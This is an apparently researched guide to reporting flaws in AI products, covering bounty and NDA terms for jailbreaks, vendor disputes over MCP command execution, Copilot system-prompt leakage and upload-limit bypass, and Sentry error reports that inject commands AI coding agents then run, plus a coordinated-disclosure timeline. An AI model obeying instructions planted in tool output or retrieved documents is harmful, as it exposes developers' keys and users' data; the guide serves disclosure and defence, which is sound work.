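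A coordinator is useful when several vendors must prepare fixes before anyone publishes, when the reporter can't tell who owns a component, or when the reporter fears legal trouble. It is a poor first choice for a live leak from a known product, since it can't switch off the product and would have to contact the operator anyway. It also can't make a vendor accept a kind of flaw the vendor excludes.

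The operator is the best default because sending the report to the wrong party does less harm in that case. If the cause turns out to be in the weights, the operator can still switch off a feature, add a filter or complain to its supplier. A model provider that receives a report about a fault in someone else's application can often only reply that the fault isn't its own. The model provider should come first in two cases, when a jailbreak gives dangerous knowledge without any application being involved and when the flaw is in weights that the reporter ran privately.

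### Open weights that someone else has altered

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on medical conversations and publishes the result under a new name. A clinic's chatbot uses the new version and gives dangerous advice about doses. Contracts and local law may divide liability, but a tester can find out who is able to fix the flaw by comparing the failure rates of the original model and the altered one.

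If only the altered version fails, whoever altered it is responsible for the repair, and the maker of the original can do little. If both versions fail at similar rates, the report goes to the maker of the original, with a copy to whoever altered it, who would have to repeat the extra training on a corrected original. If both versions fail but the altered one fails much more often, both parties contributed, and each should get both failure rates. The clinic's supplier needs to know in every case, because it chose the model and can stop using it. A host that compressed the weights is responsible for any failure the compression caused.

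Some people remove a model's safety training on purpose and publish the result. They would see no flaw to fix, and the original provider can't recall copies that others have downloaded. In that case, the useful recipients are the website that distributes the modified model, the host that offers it, and any deployer whose own policy it breaks.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues do not say who is responsible for altered copies, but they propose a standard notice that would help. It would identify the exact file version and the stage at which the problem arose. A supplier could then mark its own copy as unaffected if, for example, later training removed the problem or guardrails cover it. Until such notices exist, a report should name the file versions of both the original and the altered model.

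In 2024 Sidhpurwala and colleagues found little documentation of how Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, handled reports. Its button for reporting a model opened a public discussion. A reporter with a working jailbreak should therefore check whether it still does before using it, or contact the model's maker privately.

### Whether the recipient has a channel

Many AI vendors have no channel for receiving reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked for one at 264 companies from the AI product lists of the market analyst Gartner and found none at 96 of them (36%). About 40% of the companies paid rewards for reports (bug bounties), and about 16% accepted reports without paying. Another 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact.

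Of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws or products in their policies. Model providers did best, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning, 68% had no channel. The researchers sorted all the vendors into three postures.

| Posture | Vendors | What a reporter meets |
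|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 actively encourage AI reports, 29 add AI products or flaws to an ordinary policy, and 8 send AI problems to a separate address without a reward |
| Silent | 115 | A channel with no rules about AI; 49 of these use a bounty platform whose form has AI categories |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel, and 7 refuse AI reports |

A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy does not mention them. The policy of the code editor Cursor did not, but Cursor still repaired a flaw in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code through its agent. Policies that mention AI also tend to be better in other ways. Some legal protection for researchers was promised in 67% of them, compared with 18% of the others, and response times were described in 65%, compared with 31%.

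Whether a vendor accepts a flaw depends heavily on the flaw's category. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies that mention AI put each category in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model's private details) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
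| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is useful to a reporter because one flaw can often fit two rows. EchoLeak, for example, was both a prompt injection and an outsider's access to an employee's files. A reporter who has demonstrated that kind of access should put it in the title, because every policy that listed access to data accepted it. A reporter should still call a jailbreak a jailbreak if it reached nobody else's data.

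Vendors most often excluded a flaw because it had no demonstrable impact (8 cases), the model was behaving as expected (7), or nobody could reproduce it consistently (5). A reporter can answer the objections about impact and reproducibility in advance by showing the flaw's effect on a test account and stating how often the failure occurs.

The situation for an ordinary deployer is probably worse than these figures indicate. Gartner's lists cover companies that sell AI products and leave out the many businesses that, like the furniture shop, add a ready-made chat to a website. A preliminary look by Piao and colleagues suggested that such businesses had not started to mention AI flaws. The policies also date from August 2025 or earlier.

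To find a contact, a reporter can search the places Piao and colleagues searched: the company's website, the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and security.txt, a file where many websites publish their security contact.

### What seven large companies accept

Large companies have reporting channels, but a flaw in the weights often doesn't fit them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reviewed the options for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. The table's entries for Microsoft and Amazon rely mainly on policies that Piao and colleagues collected in 2025, so these entries are the most likely to be out of date.

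| Company | Security flaws | Jailbreaks and harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public security bounty; a separate safety bounty covers agents hijacked by prompt injection | Outside both public programmes, with rare exceptions; a private programme takes universal jailbreaks in biology |
| Anthropic | Public bounty on HackerOne | Outside that bounty, but an email address takes them; separate programmes for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and universal jailbreaks in biology |
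| Google | Accepted, including theft of a model's design or weights | Outside; users can rate an answer or report a legal problem within the product |
| Microsoft | Accepted, with a separate severity scale for AI | Unclear for jailbreaks; a prompt injection counts if it affects the user's security |
| Amazon | Accepted | Some content problems count as questions of responsible use, not security |
| Meta | Accepted if the flaw is consistently reproducible | Outside |
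| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Accepted | Outside; a separate safety address takes them |

OpenAI's two public programmes have different terms, but choosing the wrong one matters little, because its teams can move a report between them. The safety programme may also pay for a flaw outside its list if the flaw leads directly to harm and OpenAI could take a specific step to fix it. A jailbreak is unlikely to get a CVE number, since OpenAI's policy on assigning them excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around content rules.

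Anthropic has published two addresses for reporting jailbreaks. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists a mailbox called `usersafety`, and the rules it posted on HackerOne in May 2026 list one called `modelbugbounty`. The newer address is the safer choice, and sending a copy to the other does no harm. Anyone can write to these mailboxes without signing anything, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to take a dangerous jailbreak. Their concern about legal protection is better founded. Anthropic promises not to sue people whose research follows its disclosure policy, but that policy doesn't cover adversarial testing of its models. In contrast, a 2024 copy of OpenAI's security bounty explicitly extended legal protection to research on model behaviour.

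Companies that publish a safety address may still not answer reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback buttons, and found no acknowledgement and no place to describe a method rather than a single answer. They suspect that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports partly because a record of known risks could be used against them in court. One unanswered email can't establish that this was xAI's reason, but it does show that reporters should set a date for following up.

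When a product has several suppliers, the rules on other companies' components affect who should receive the report. Anthropic's disclosure policy does not cover systems that a third party owns or runs, even under an Anthropic web address, and Anthropic tells reporters to send a separate report to each affected organisation. Under the HackerOne rules, Anthropic may share a report with a third party that needs to act on it, and the reporter may get 100 dollars if the third party then fixes the flaw through Anthropic. Anthropic also leaves some risks to the user. For example, it does not count it as a vulnerability in Claude Code if a user lets Claude Code accept its own edits automatically and other software on the computer then runs an altered file. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers covers OpenAI's own products and the software it distributes.

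The policy's exclusion of third-party systems also suggests where to report a flaw in a cloud-hosted model, though the policy doesn't name the clouds. A serving or access fault in Claude on Amazon Bedrock should go to AWS. On Claude Platform on AWS, serving faults should go to Anthropic and login faults to AWS. For Claude on Google Cloud, an outside reporter has to ask the customer whether Google or Anthropic manages the version the customer uses. Serving faults in OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud should go to Microsoft. A jailbreak that works however the model is accessed should go to the model provider, wherever the reporter first saw it.

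These rules change often. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes in the policies of 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. Hale (2026) reported on 3 November 2026, in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, that OpenAI was raising its bounty rewards. Reporters should read the policy on the day they send the report and keep a copy, because Anthropic, for one, applies the version in force when it received the report.

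### When a bounty agreement blocks the second report

Programmes that pay for dangerous jailbreaks usually require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to 35,000 dollars for a new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted applicants sign an NDA. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI (2026) runs a similar private programme that also requires an NDA. It doubled its top reward to 50,000 dollars in July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's terms as covering all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

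In the invented example of a biological jailbreak, the researcher might join Anthropic's programme, submit the wording, and then discover that it also works on OpenAI's model. Because the wording is now part of a confidential submission, sending it to OpenAI could breach the agreement with Anthropic. The same problem arises if the researcher joins OpenAI's programme first. The second company stays exposed until the first one consents or passes on the warning, or until someone else finds the same wording. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous rather than a clear prohibition, but a person without a lawyer may reasonably decide to stay silent.

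The agreements do serve a purpose, since publishing the wording before a repair could help people who want to cause serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA should protect harmful outputs and full prompts. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, gives a jailbreak its lowest score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. But telling a second developer privately doesn't make the method public, so an agreement that forbids it adds little protection against misuse and leaves that developer's users at risk.

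Anthropic has set looser terms elsewhere. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected vendors. The programme pays nothing and covers only one model and one kind of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government's order against Fable 5, not to a difference in the danger. They may be right, but Anthropic has some reason to set stricter terms for biological jailbreaks, because the text of a biological answer can itself be dangerous.

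Anthropic's rules for ordinary security flaws fall in between. Anthropic asks finders not to tell any third party about a vulnerability in its systems until it confirms in writing, but promises never to restrict reports of similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services. A finder can therefore tell OpenAI about a similar vulnerability in OpenAI's product. The rules are less clear on whether the finder can warn a shop that the vulnerability in Anthropic's software exposes the shop's customers. The finder should name the shop in the first message to Anthropic and ask for written confirmation.

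Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let researchers report flaws to governments and every affected developer, and describe their work in general terms after a fix. In the longer run, they propose an independent body that would take reports year-round, grade them on a common scale, warn all affected developers at once and pay rewards from a shared fund. They point to FLARE-AI, which feeds reports into CERT/CC's process, as an early step. Both find jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from such terms, but Anthropic's published rules confirm their account of its NDA.

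Developers can already share such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has an information-sharing agreement with members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. A finder who has already signed an NDA can ask the first developer to pass the jailbreak on through the Forum and to confirm that it has done so.

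A finder who hasn't yet signed a programme's terms has more choice. Before applying, the finder should check, as far as usage rules allow, whether the same wording works on other companies' models. If it does, the finder can ask the programme, before submitting anything, for written permission to tell those companies, naming each one. If the programme refuses, the finder can write to each company's open address instead, though this may mean giving up the reward.

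## When every party declines the flaw

A report can reach the right organisation and still achieve nothing, because the people who read it accept the facts but not that they amount to a flaw. They usually say that the product works as designed, that the behaviour is a known limit of language models, or that preventing it is the customer's job. Each reason is sometimes correct, but in a layered product every party can give one in good faith, and nobody fixes the flaw. This happened, at least in part, in three disputes in 2026, over a protocol from Anthropic, an assistant from Microsoft and the error-tracking service Sentry.

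### MCP: the behaviour is "expected"

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets AI applications use programs called MCP servers, such as GitHub's. If the server is on the user's own computer, the application usually starts it by a method called STDIO. The application runs a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with the new program through standard input and output, the text channels an operating system gives every program.

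The command is supposed to start an MCP server, but STDIO runs it even if the server fails to start, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Stands By MCP STDIO Design That Researchers Say Enables Command Execution*. Suppose a company's website for building AI agents has a form where users add an MCP server by typing its command. A stranger could type a command that copies the company's secret keys to another computer. The website would show an error because no server had started, but the keys would already have been copied.

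OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (April 2026) calls this a critical flaw in all of Anthropic's official software kits for MCP. OX's researchers exploited the behaviour through the web pages of AI frameworks, gaps in products that had added protections, and prompt injection in code editors. They also submitted a harmless test server to 11 directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it. They ran commands on six live platforms.

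OX Security estimates that the flaw affects software with over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. Those figures describe how widely people use the software and probably overstate the danger, because an attacker also needs a way to get text into the configuration. The company's own safety advice is mainly about preventing that.

The researchers repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the protocol. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". By OX Security's account, it regarded STDIO as a secure default and held developers responsible for checking what goes into the configuration. Anthropic thus gave two of the usual reasons at once. Its position is known mainly through OX Security, the company it turned down, which quotes only one word of the reply, so Anthropic may have made a fuller argument. Particle.news reports that Anthropic later updated its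 guidance on STDIO.

OX Security then reported the problem to the affected projects one by one, in more than 30 disclosures. It lists ten resulting CVE entries:

| Product | How the attacker gets in | Status in the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | Its web page | Reported |
| LiteLLM | Configuration text from a logged-in user | Patched |
| Agent Zero | Its web page, without a login | Reported |
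| Fay Framework | Its web page, without a login | Reported |
| Bisheng | Its web page, with a login that anyone can create | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | Its web page, without a login | Reported |
| Jaaz | Its web page, without a login | Reported |
| Upsonic | Extra arguments that get around its list of allowed commands | Warning |
| Windsurf | Prompt injection, without a click by the user | Reported |
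| DocsGPT | Interception of traffic to switch the connection type | Patched |

The list gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same number, CVE-2026-33224. A CVE record covers one vulnerability, so one of the two entries is probably a misprint, and anyone citing either should check its number first. Only three of the ten products had a patch.

All ten entries name a product that uses MCP, and none names MCP itself. This is weak evidence for Anthropic's view that the mistakes were in the applications. The researchers went to the projects after Anthropic had declined, so they were most likely to get records naming those projects.

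According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO has defended the design by arguing that STDIO is no more dangerous than `npm install`, the command programmers use to add other people's code to a project. ARMO says teams should be as careful with MCP servers as with any other outside code. Patch Day Alert finds this technically sound but beside the point. It asks whether the designer of a protocol that runs commands without ever checking them bears some responsibility once the same mistake has led to more than 14 CVE records.

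ARMO's comparison works well for the most common cases in the table. If a website let strangers choose which packages to install on its server, few people would blame npm. But when many separate teams make the same mistake with the same software kit, the kit probably makes that mistake too easy.

The repair that OX Security wanted would also have done less than the company claimed. OX proposed that the official kits run only commands from an approved list or a declared manifest, and expected this to protect every downstream project instantly, but projects would first have had to install the new version. Upsonic already had a list of allowed commands, and the researchers got around it with arguments to `npx` and `npm`, which run and install packages. A similar list in Anthropic's kits would need to control the arguments as well as the command names.

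### Copilot: not a security vulnerability

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had closed without a fix. HackingPassion describes a leak of the system prompt through prompt injection, a way to bypass file upload limits, and a way to run commands in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code. Russell uploaded forbidden files by encoding them in base64, which turns any file into plain text. TecnetOne mentions direct and indirect prompt injection, which may account for the fourth finding. Microsoft replied that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

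Microsoft's bounty rules suggest a reason, though they govern payment and may not be the ones used to close these cases. Prompt injection typically earns no bounty if its security impact is limited to the attacker. A user who extracts the system prompt learns Microsoft's instructions but takes nothing from another user. Running commands in the sandbox is harmless as long as the isolation holds, since the sandbox exists to run code. Indirect injection is a closer case, because the person who plants the text may not be the person using Copilot. Even then, the attacker gains nothing if the system prompt appears only on the victim's screen.

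Microsoft did fix another Copilot attack about a week after Russell's disclosure. As HackingPassion describes it, the victim clicked a link, and Copilot took commands from the attacker's server. It could give away the victim's name, location, recent files and past conversations, even after the victim had closed Copilot. Someone else's text steered Copilot in that attack too, but this time it exposed a victim's private data. Judging by these cases, Microsoft applied its criterion fairly consistently.

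The criterion has two weaknesses. First, it considers each finding alone, while real attacks often combine small gaps, as EchoLeak did with four. Russell's bypass of the upload limits would deserve a second look if someone found a use for the forbidden files. Second, a behaviour can be a flaw without being a vulnerability. Microsoft had a policy against those files but Copilot accepted them, and a reply about security doesn't explain why the policy exists if nobody enforces it.

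Microsoft also tells reporters to send vulnerabilities in the OpenAI model to OpenAI. But OpenAI would have little reason to accept a report that Microsoft's product leaked Microsoft's instructions. If a weakness in the model and Microsoft's prompt together cause a leak, each company can truthfully say that the other is partly responsible.

TecnetOne asks whether Russell found actual threats or known limitations of language models. A finder can partly answer this by sending the same inputs to another company's similar assistant, since a general limitation of language models should appear there too.

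### Sentry: "technically not defensible"

Sentry collects error reports from other companies' software. A website that uses Sentry contains a key, called a DSN, that visitors' browsers use to send reports. The key is public because every browser needs it, and people can use it to submit reports but not to read them. Sentry also runs an MCP server that lets AI coding agents read the reports.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that combined the two. The researchers used a website's public key to send Sentry an invented error with a command under the heading "Resolution". Sentry's server passed it on in the same format as Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked an agent such as Claude Code or Cursor to fix the open errors, the agent ran the command with the developer's privileges. A criminal could have collected cloud keys and access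 tokens this way.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack succeeded 85% of the time in tests involving more than 100 organisations, and Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations whose keys accepted invented reports. The 2,388 figure shows only that the keys work as Sentry intends. An organisation is in danger if one of its developers connects an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands, and nobody knows how many of the 2,388 have such a developer.

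The researchers reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to the researchers, as cited by Forkast, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Hyrax's *Agentjacking* (2026) adds that Sentry pointed to software that model vendors run against such attacks. Sentry did set up a filter that blocks one specific piece of text, but an attacker can use different text.

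Sentry is partly right, because it can't know whether a browser really crashed or list every sentence that might mislead an agent. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet Security itself calls the flaw "a limitation of the models themselves", which is close to Sentry's defence.

But the same researchers also blame the combination of Sentry's open intake and its MCP server, and this is a stronger case against Sentry. The company controls how that server presents text from strangers. It could mark which fields came from outside and remove their headings and code blocks, so that an invented "Resolution" no longer looks like Sentry's advice. Agents might still obey the text. A finder could measure the difference on a private Sentry project by sending the fake report 50 times with the formatting and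 50 times without it. If the attack succeeded much less often without the formatting, Sentry's claim that it can't defend against the attack would be too broad.

The makers of the agents can do more. Forkast, citing VentureBeat, reports that the monitoring and ticketing tools Datadog, PagerDuty and Jira have the same weakness. A fix by Sentry would cover only Sentry, whereas an agent that asked for approval before running a command found in a tool's output would be safer with all of them. The makers could reply that users already choose how much to approve, the same difficulty that arose over GitHub's MCP server. Developers can deny their agents access to the command line, but the agents would then lose much of what makes them useful.

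Security vendors who comment on a flaw tend to recommend a fix in the layer their own product covers. Hyrax, which checks code changes before programmers merge them, presents that check as the most durable protection. The check could catch a harmful change to the code, but by then the attacker's command has already run on the developer's machine.

### Four tests of responsibility

When the parties disagree, an outsider needs a principle for deciding who should act. Four are in common use, and they can lead to very different conclusions, as the MCP dispute shows.

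Under CoSAI's rule, each component should have exactly one accountable party. In its example of a chatbot that leaks personal data, four parties each have their own controls, so investigators can ask which controls failed and who must repair each one. CoSAI wants this to replace the usual cycle in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model.

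For MCP, CoSAI seems to favour the researchers. It gives companies that supply agent frameworks the primary responsibility for safety controls when an agent runs a tool, and application developers a supporting one. Anthropic's kits run tools, so Anthropic looks like the accountable party. But several products in the table are also frameworks, and they contain Anthropic's kit. The component belongs to Anthropic if it is the code that starts a program, and to the project if it is the web form that accepts a command from a stranger. CoSAI's rule doesn't define where one component ends and the next begins, which is what the parties are arguing about.

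CoSAI doesn't always follow the rule either. Its "primary" and "supporting" roles assign two parties to one control, and one entry in its table of responsibility for prompts is "Shared". The rule works best for companies that have agreed on a list of components in a contract before anything goes wrong. Most open-source projects that use MCP have no such contract with Anthropic.

A second principle gives the job to whoever can fix the flaw most cheaply, a party the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". OX Security relies on this idea when it compares one change in Anthropic's kits with repairs in more than 200 open-source projects. The comparison leaves out the cost to developers who legitimately use STDIO to start all sorts of programs, since a strict list of commands would break some of their work. A project with an exposed form can often just remove the form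 or restrict it to administrators. Each such repair is cheap, but somebody has to make it, and six of the ten listed products were still marked only as reported. On balance this test points to Anthropic, though less clearly than the researchers suggest, and nobody has published an estimate of what either repair would cost.

The third principle concerns who controls the default, since most developers never change one. Anthropic chose how its kits handle a command when a developer adds nothing. In December 2025 it announced that it was donating MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, so others may now have a say in changing it. Applications have defaults too. OX Security found five coding tools vulnerable, including Cursor, VS Code and Claude Code, and states that Windsurf was the only one where the attack needed no user action. Elsewhere on the same page, it lists Cursor with Windsurf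 under such attacks. If Windsurf was the exception, its design must have removed a step that protected users of the other tools.

The fourth principle is to find who promised the user security. Courts can apply it without knowing anything about software, as the Canadian court did when it held an airline to its chatbot's account of bereavement fares. Users of a website for building agents rely on that website. They may never have heard of MCP, and Anthropic promised them nothing. Anthropic's reported claim that STDIO is a secure default is a promise to developers, on the condition that they check their input. Upsonic's list of allowed commands was also a promise, and it failed. The principle therefore points to the projects, except where developers relied on Anthropic's claim and checked their input.

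| Test | Who should act on MCP | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One accountable party per component | Anthropic for running the command; the project for the form that accepts it | The parties disagree about where the components divide |
| Cheapest repair | Probably Anthropic | Nobody has measured the costs, and a simple list of commands can fail |
| Control of the default | Anthropic for its kits; the application for its own settings | Several defaults contribute to one attack |
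| Promise to the user | The project | Anthropic made developers a conditional promise |

The projects should repair their exposed forms whoever is right about the protocol, because strangers can use those forms today. The argument for a change by Anthropic is that it could protect future projects from the same mistake. Neither repair makes the other unnecessary, so it was reasonable for the researchers to ask for both.

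Sentry does worse than Anthropic on the promise test. Tenet Security points out that Sentry's documentation describes the public key as safe to include in a website. That was true while only people read the error reports. Sentry then connected the reports to agents that can act on them, and it was responsible for both the promise and the connection.

### What EU law assigns

CoSAI sets no penalties and leaves liability to laws and contracts. Two EU laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, give the parties some legal duties to one another, but several of these have not yet taken effect.

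The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Under Article 13, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source one, must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. The manufacturer must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product and share the code of any fix it has written for the component. So, for example, if the maker of a code editor thinks an MCP kit is vulnerable and the kit's maintainers call the behaviour expected, the editor's maker still has to protect its own customers.

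The Act doesn't oblige the maintainers to agree. They have their own duties if they count as a manufacturer, and lighter ones, without fines, if they count as a "steward" that supports open-source software without selling it. The Act mostly doesn't cover online services that aren't part of a product the customer installs, so it probably doesn't cover the furniture shop's web chat.

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) gives "deployer" its own meaning, the organisation that uses an AI system, and normally calls the company that builds the product a "provider". If the furniture shop buys a finished chat service, the seller is the provider and the shop is the deployer. If the shop builds the chat itself and runs it under its own name, it is both. A report that cites the Act should use the Act's words, or a recipient may mistake someone else's duties for its own.

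| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14) | The manufacturer, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 11 September 2026 |
| Report component flaws upstream and deal with them in the product (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13) | The manufacturer, to the component's maker | 11 December 2027 |
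| Document the capabilities and limitations of a general-purpose model (AI Act, Article 53) | The model provider, to companies that build AI systems on the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Agree in writing on information and technical access (AI Act, Article 25) | A supplier and the provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Watch how a high-risk system performs and report risks (AI Act, Article 26) | The deployer, to the provider and the authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

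An amending law that took effect in July 2026 set the later dates for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet Article 53.

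Few of the disputes above would fall under the high-risk rules, because a coding assistant or a shop's chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system. Article 25 also exempts open-source tools other than general-purpose models, which would probably exempt MCP anyway. Article 53 is more useful because when a model provider declines a flaw as a known limit, a company that builds on the model can ask where the provider documented that limit. If the documentation doesn't mention it, the provider needs to add it, even if it never changes the model. Models with open weights are excepted unless they are among the most powerful ones.

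Neither law determines who compensates the victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer and, in some cases, from the maker of a defective component. The directive excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a company that builds such software into a product is liable for its defects. It covers only harm to individuals, so a business whose keys were stolen would have to rely on its contracts or national law.

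### What a finder can do after a refusal

The finder should first ask for the reason for the refusal in writing. Vendors' replies often reach the public as one or two quoted words, and a full explanation may show that the vendor misread the report or would accept it with different evidence. It may also persuade the finder that the vendor is right.

| Reason given | What to ask | Evidence that could reopen the case |
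|---|---|---|
| It works as designed | Which document describes this behaviour to customers? | A published policy or promise that the behaviour breaks; harm to a second test account |
| It is a known limit of models | Where has the provider documented the limit, and which control should contain it? | A comparable product that resists the same input; a control in the application that stops the harm |
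| It is the customer's job | Where do customers learn this, and can they do it with the settings they have? | A customer who followed the instructions and was still exposed |

A vendor that refuses a redesign may still accept a smaller change. Anthropic left its protocol alone but changed its guidance, and Sentry added a filter. The finder can ask for a warning beside the risky setting, a safer option that customers can switch on, or permission to quote the refusal to the people who now have to protect themselves. That permission is especially useful when the vendor has said the problem is the customer's responsibility, because customers need to know about the problem to deal with it.

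The next step is to report the flaw to the parties that use the component, as OX Security did. Each needs a demonstration on its own product, since a project's programmers can't repair anything based on a general complaint about MCP. This is slow work, and the published list shows only three patches from 30 disclosures. The finder can shorten it by starting with products that strangers can reach without a login. A finder who thinks the original vendor is wrong about the flaw can also apply directly to the CVE Program, although an application that shows harm to a named product has a better chance than one about a design.

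Publication is easier to justify after a refusal, because the finder is no longer waiting for the vendor to prepare a repair. But the organisations downstream may still need time. OX Security told Anthropic that it intended to publish, and Anthropic raised no objection. Tenet Security published on 9 June, six days after it told Sentry. More time would probably not have changed Sentry's answer, but the makers of the coding agents could have used it to add an approval step. Accounts of the disclosure name only Sentry as a recipient, though the researchers may have told others. A finder should give every party that could still act a copy of the report and the publication date.

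The published account should open with what users can do to protect themselves. OX Security recommends keeping MCP services off the public internet, running them in a sandbox, and never letting outside input choose the command. For Sentry, Hyrax suggests checking which of an agent's tools return text that strangers can write. The finder can withhold the exact wording of an attack if defenders can recognise it from the explanation. The account should also quote the vendor's reason for declining in full and give the vendor's best argument, since readers will otherwise hear it first from the vendor.

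When a vendor has taken only a partial measure, the finder should repeat the original test and also vary it. Sentry's filter would stop a tester who sent the blocked text again, and reporting only that result would make the problem look solved. Rewording the command and testing it on the tester's own project would show whether developers still need to protect themselves.

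## Coordinating several parties at once

When a finder writes to each affected party separately, as OX Security did, each can work at its own pace. This doesn't work when one party's fix depends on another's, or when one party's announcement would show attackers how to harm the rest. The parties then need a shared schedule, an arrangement security teams call multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

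### What changes with several owners

The router manufacturer in the earlier example could repair its product alone, but the provider, the host and the deployers of an AI product can each do only part of the work, and they may not know one another. The host knows its customers but often not what they have built, and the provider may not know the host's customers at all. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* points out that companies often build models into well-known products without the public knowing, so it is hard to list everyone who should hear about a flaw.

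Partial fixes also take different amounts of time. A deployer can add a filter in an afternoon, a host may need two weeks to test new serving software, and a provider may need months to retrain a model. An early fix can hide the flaw from a party that still needs to fix it. If the deployer's filter removes the hostile text, a provider that tries to reproduce the flaw in the deployer's app will find nothing and may close the report. The finder should therefore keep a test setup without the fixes, such as a bare API or a local copy.

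Publishing a fix can show attackers how to exploit systems that still have the flaw. When Moonshot corrected Kimi K2's chat template, hosts that had pinned the older files kept the faulty version. That fault only made the model worse at calling tools, but if it had been a security hole, anyone could have compared the two public files, worked out the attack and used it on the hosts still using the old one. Jailbreaks pose the same risk, because wording that one company announces it has blocked may still work on another company's model.

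The parties may also disagree about publication. A provider may prefer a quiet correction, while a deployer may have promised its customers prompt notice of security problems. No common rule settles this. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the Program neither follows nor requires a particular disclosure policy. The law can also override an agreed date. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities applies even to those the parties have agreed to keep secret.

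### A provider, a host and forty deployers

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model together with its chat template. A host rents out the model, and forty businesses have built products on the host's version. A tester finds that if a retrieved document contains the marker that opens the system prompt, the model treats the rest of the document as the deployer's instructions. The attack works in 44 of 50 tries on a clean local installation and 45 of 50 on the host. With the marker removed from the document, it works in 3 of 50. These numbers are invented.

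The provider can correct the template so that it removes such markers from documents, but the host has to install the corrected file. Meanwhile, each deployer can remove the markers itself and switch off tools that could leak data. The tester proposes to publish after 45 days.

| Day | Who hears | What they receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider and the host, on the same day | The full report, with the working document, all the counts and the versions tested | Name a contact; try to reproduce the attack |
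| 7 | The provider and the host together; CERT/CC if either hasn't answered | Each other's contacts and a draft schedule | Agree on a date and on who writes the public notice |
| 10 | The eight deployers with the riskiest tools, through the host | A filter, advice on which tools to switch off, and the date, but not the working document | Apply the filter; search their logs for the marker |
| 20 | The host | The corrected template, privately | Test and install it |
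| 30 | The tester | Confirmation that the host has finished | Repeat the 50 tries on the host, without any deployer's filter |
| 35 | The other 32 deployers, through the host | Notice that the host has installed a fix, and the date | Look for copies of the model that they run themselves |
| 45 | Everyone | The corrected template, the notice and a CVE record | Update private copies |

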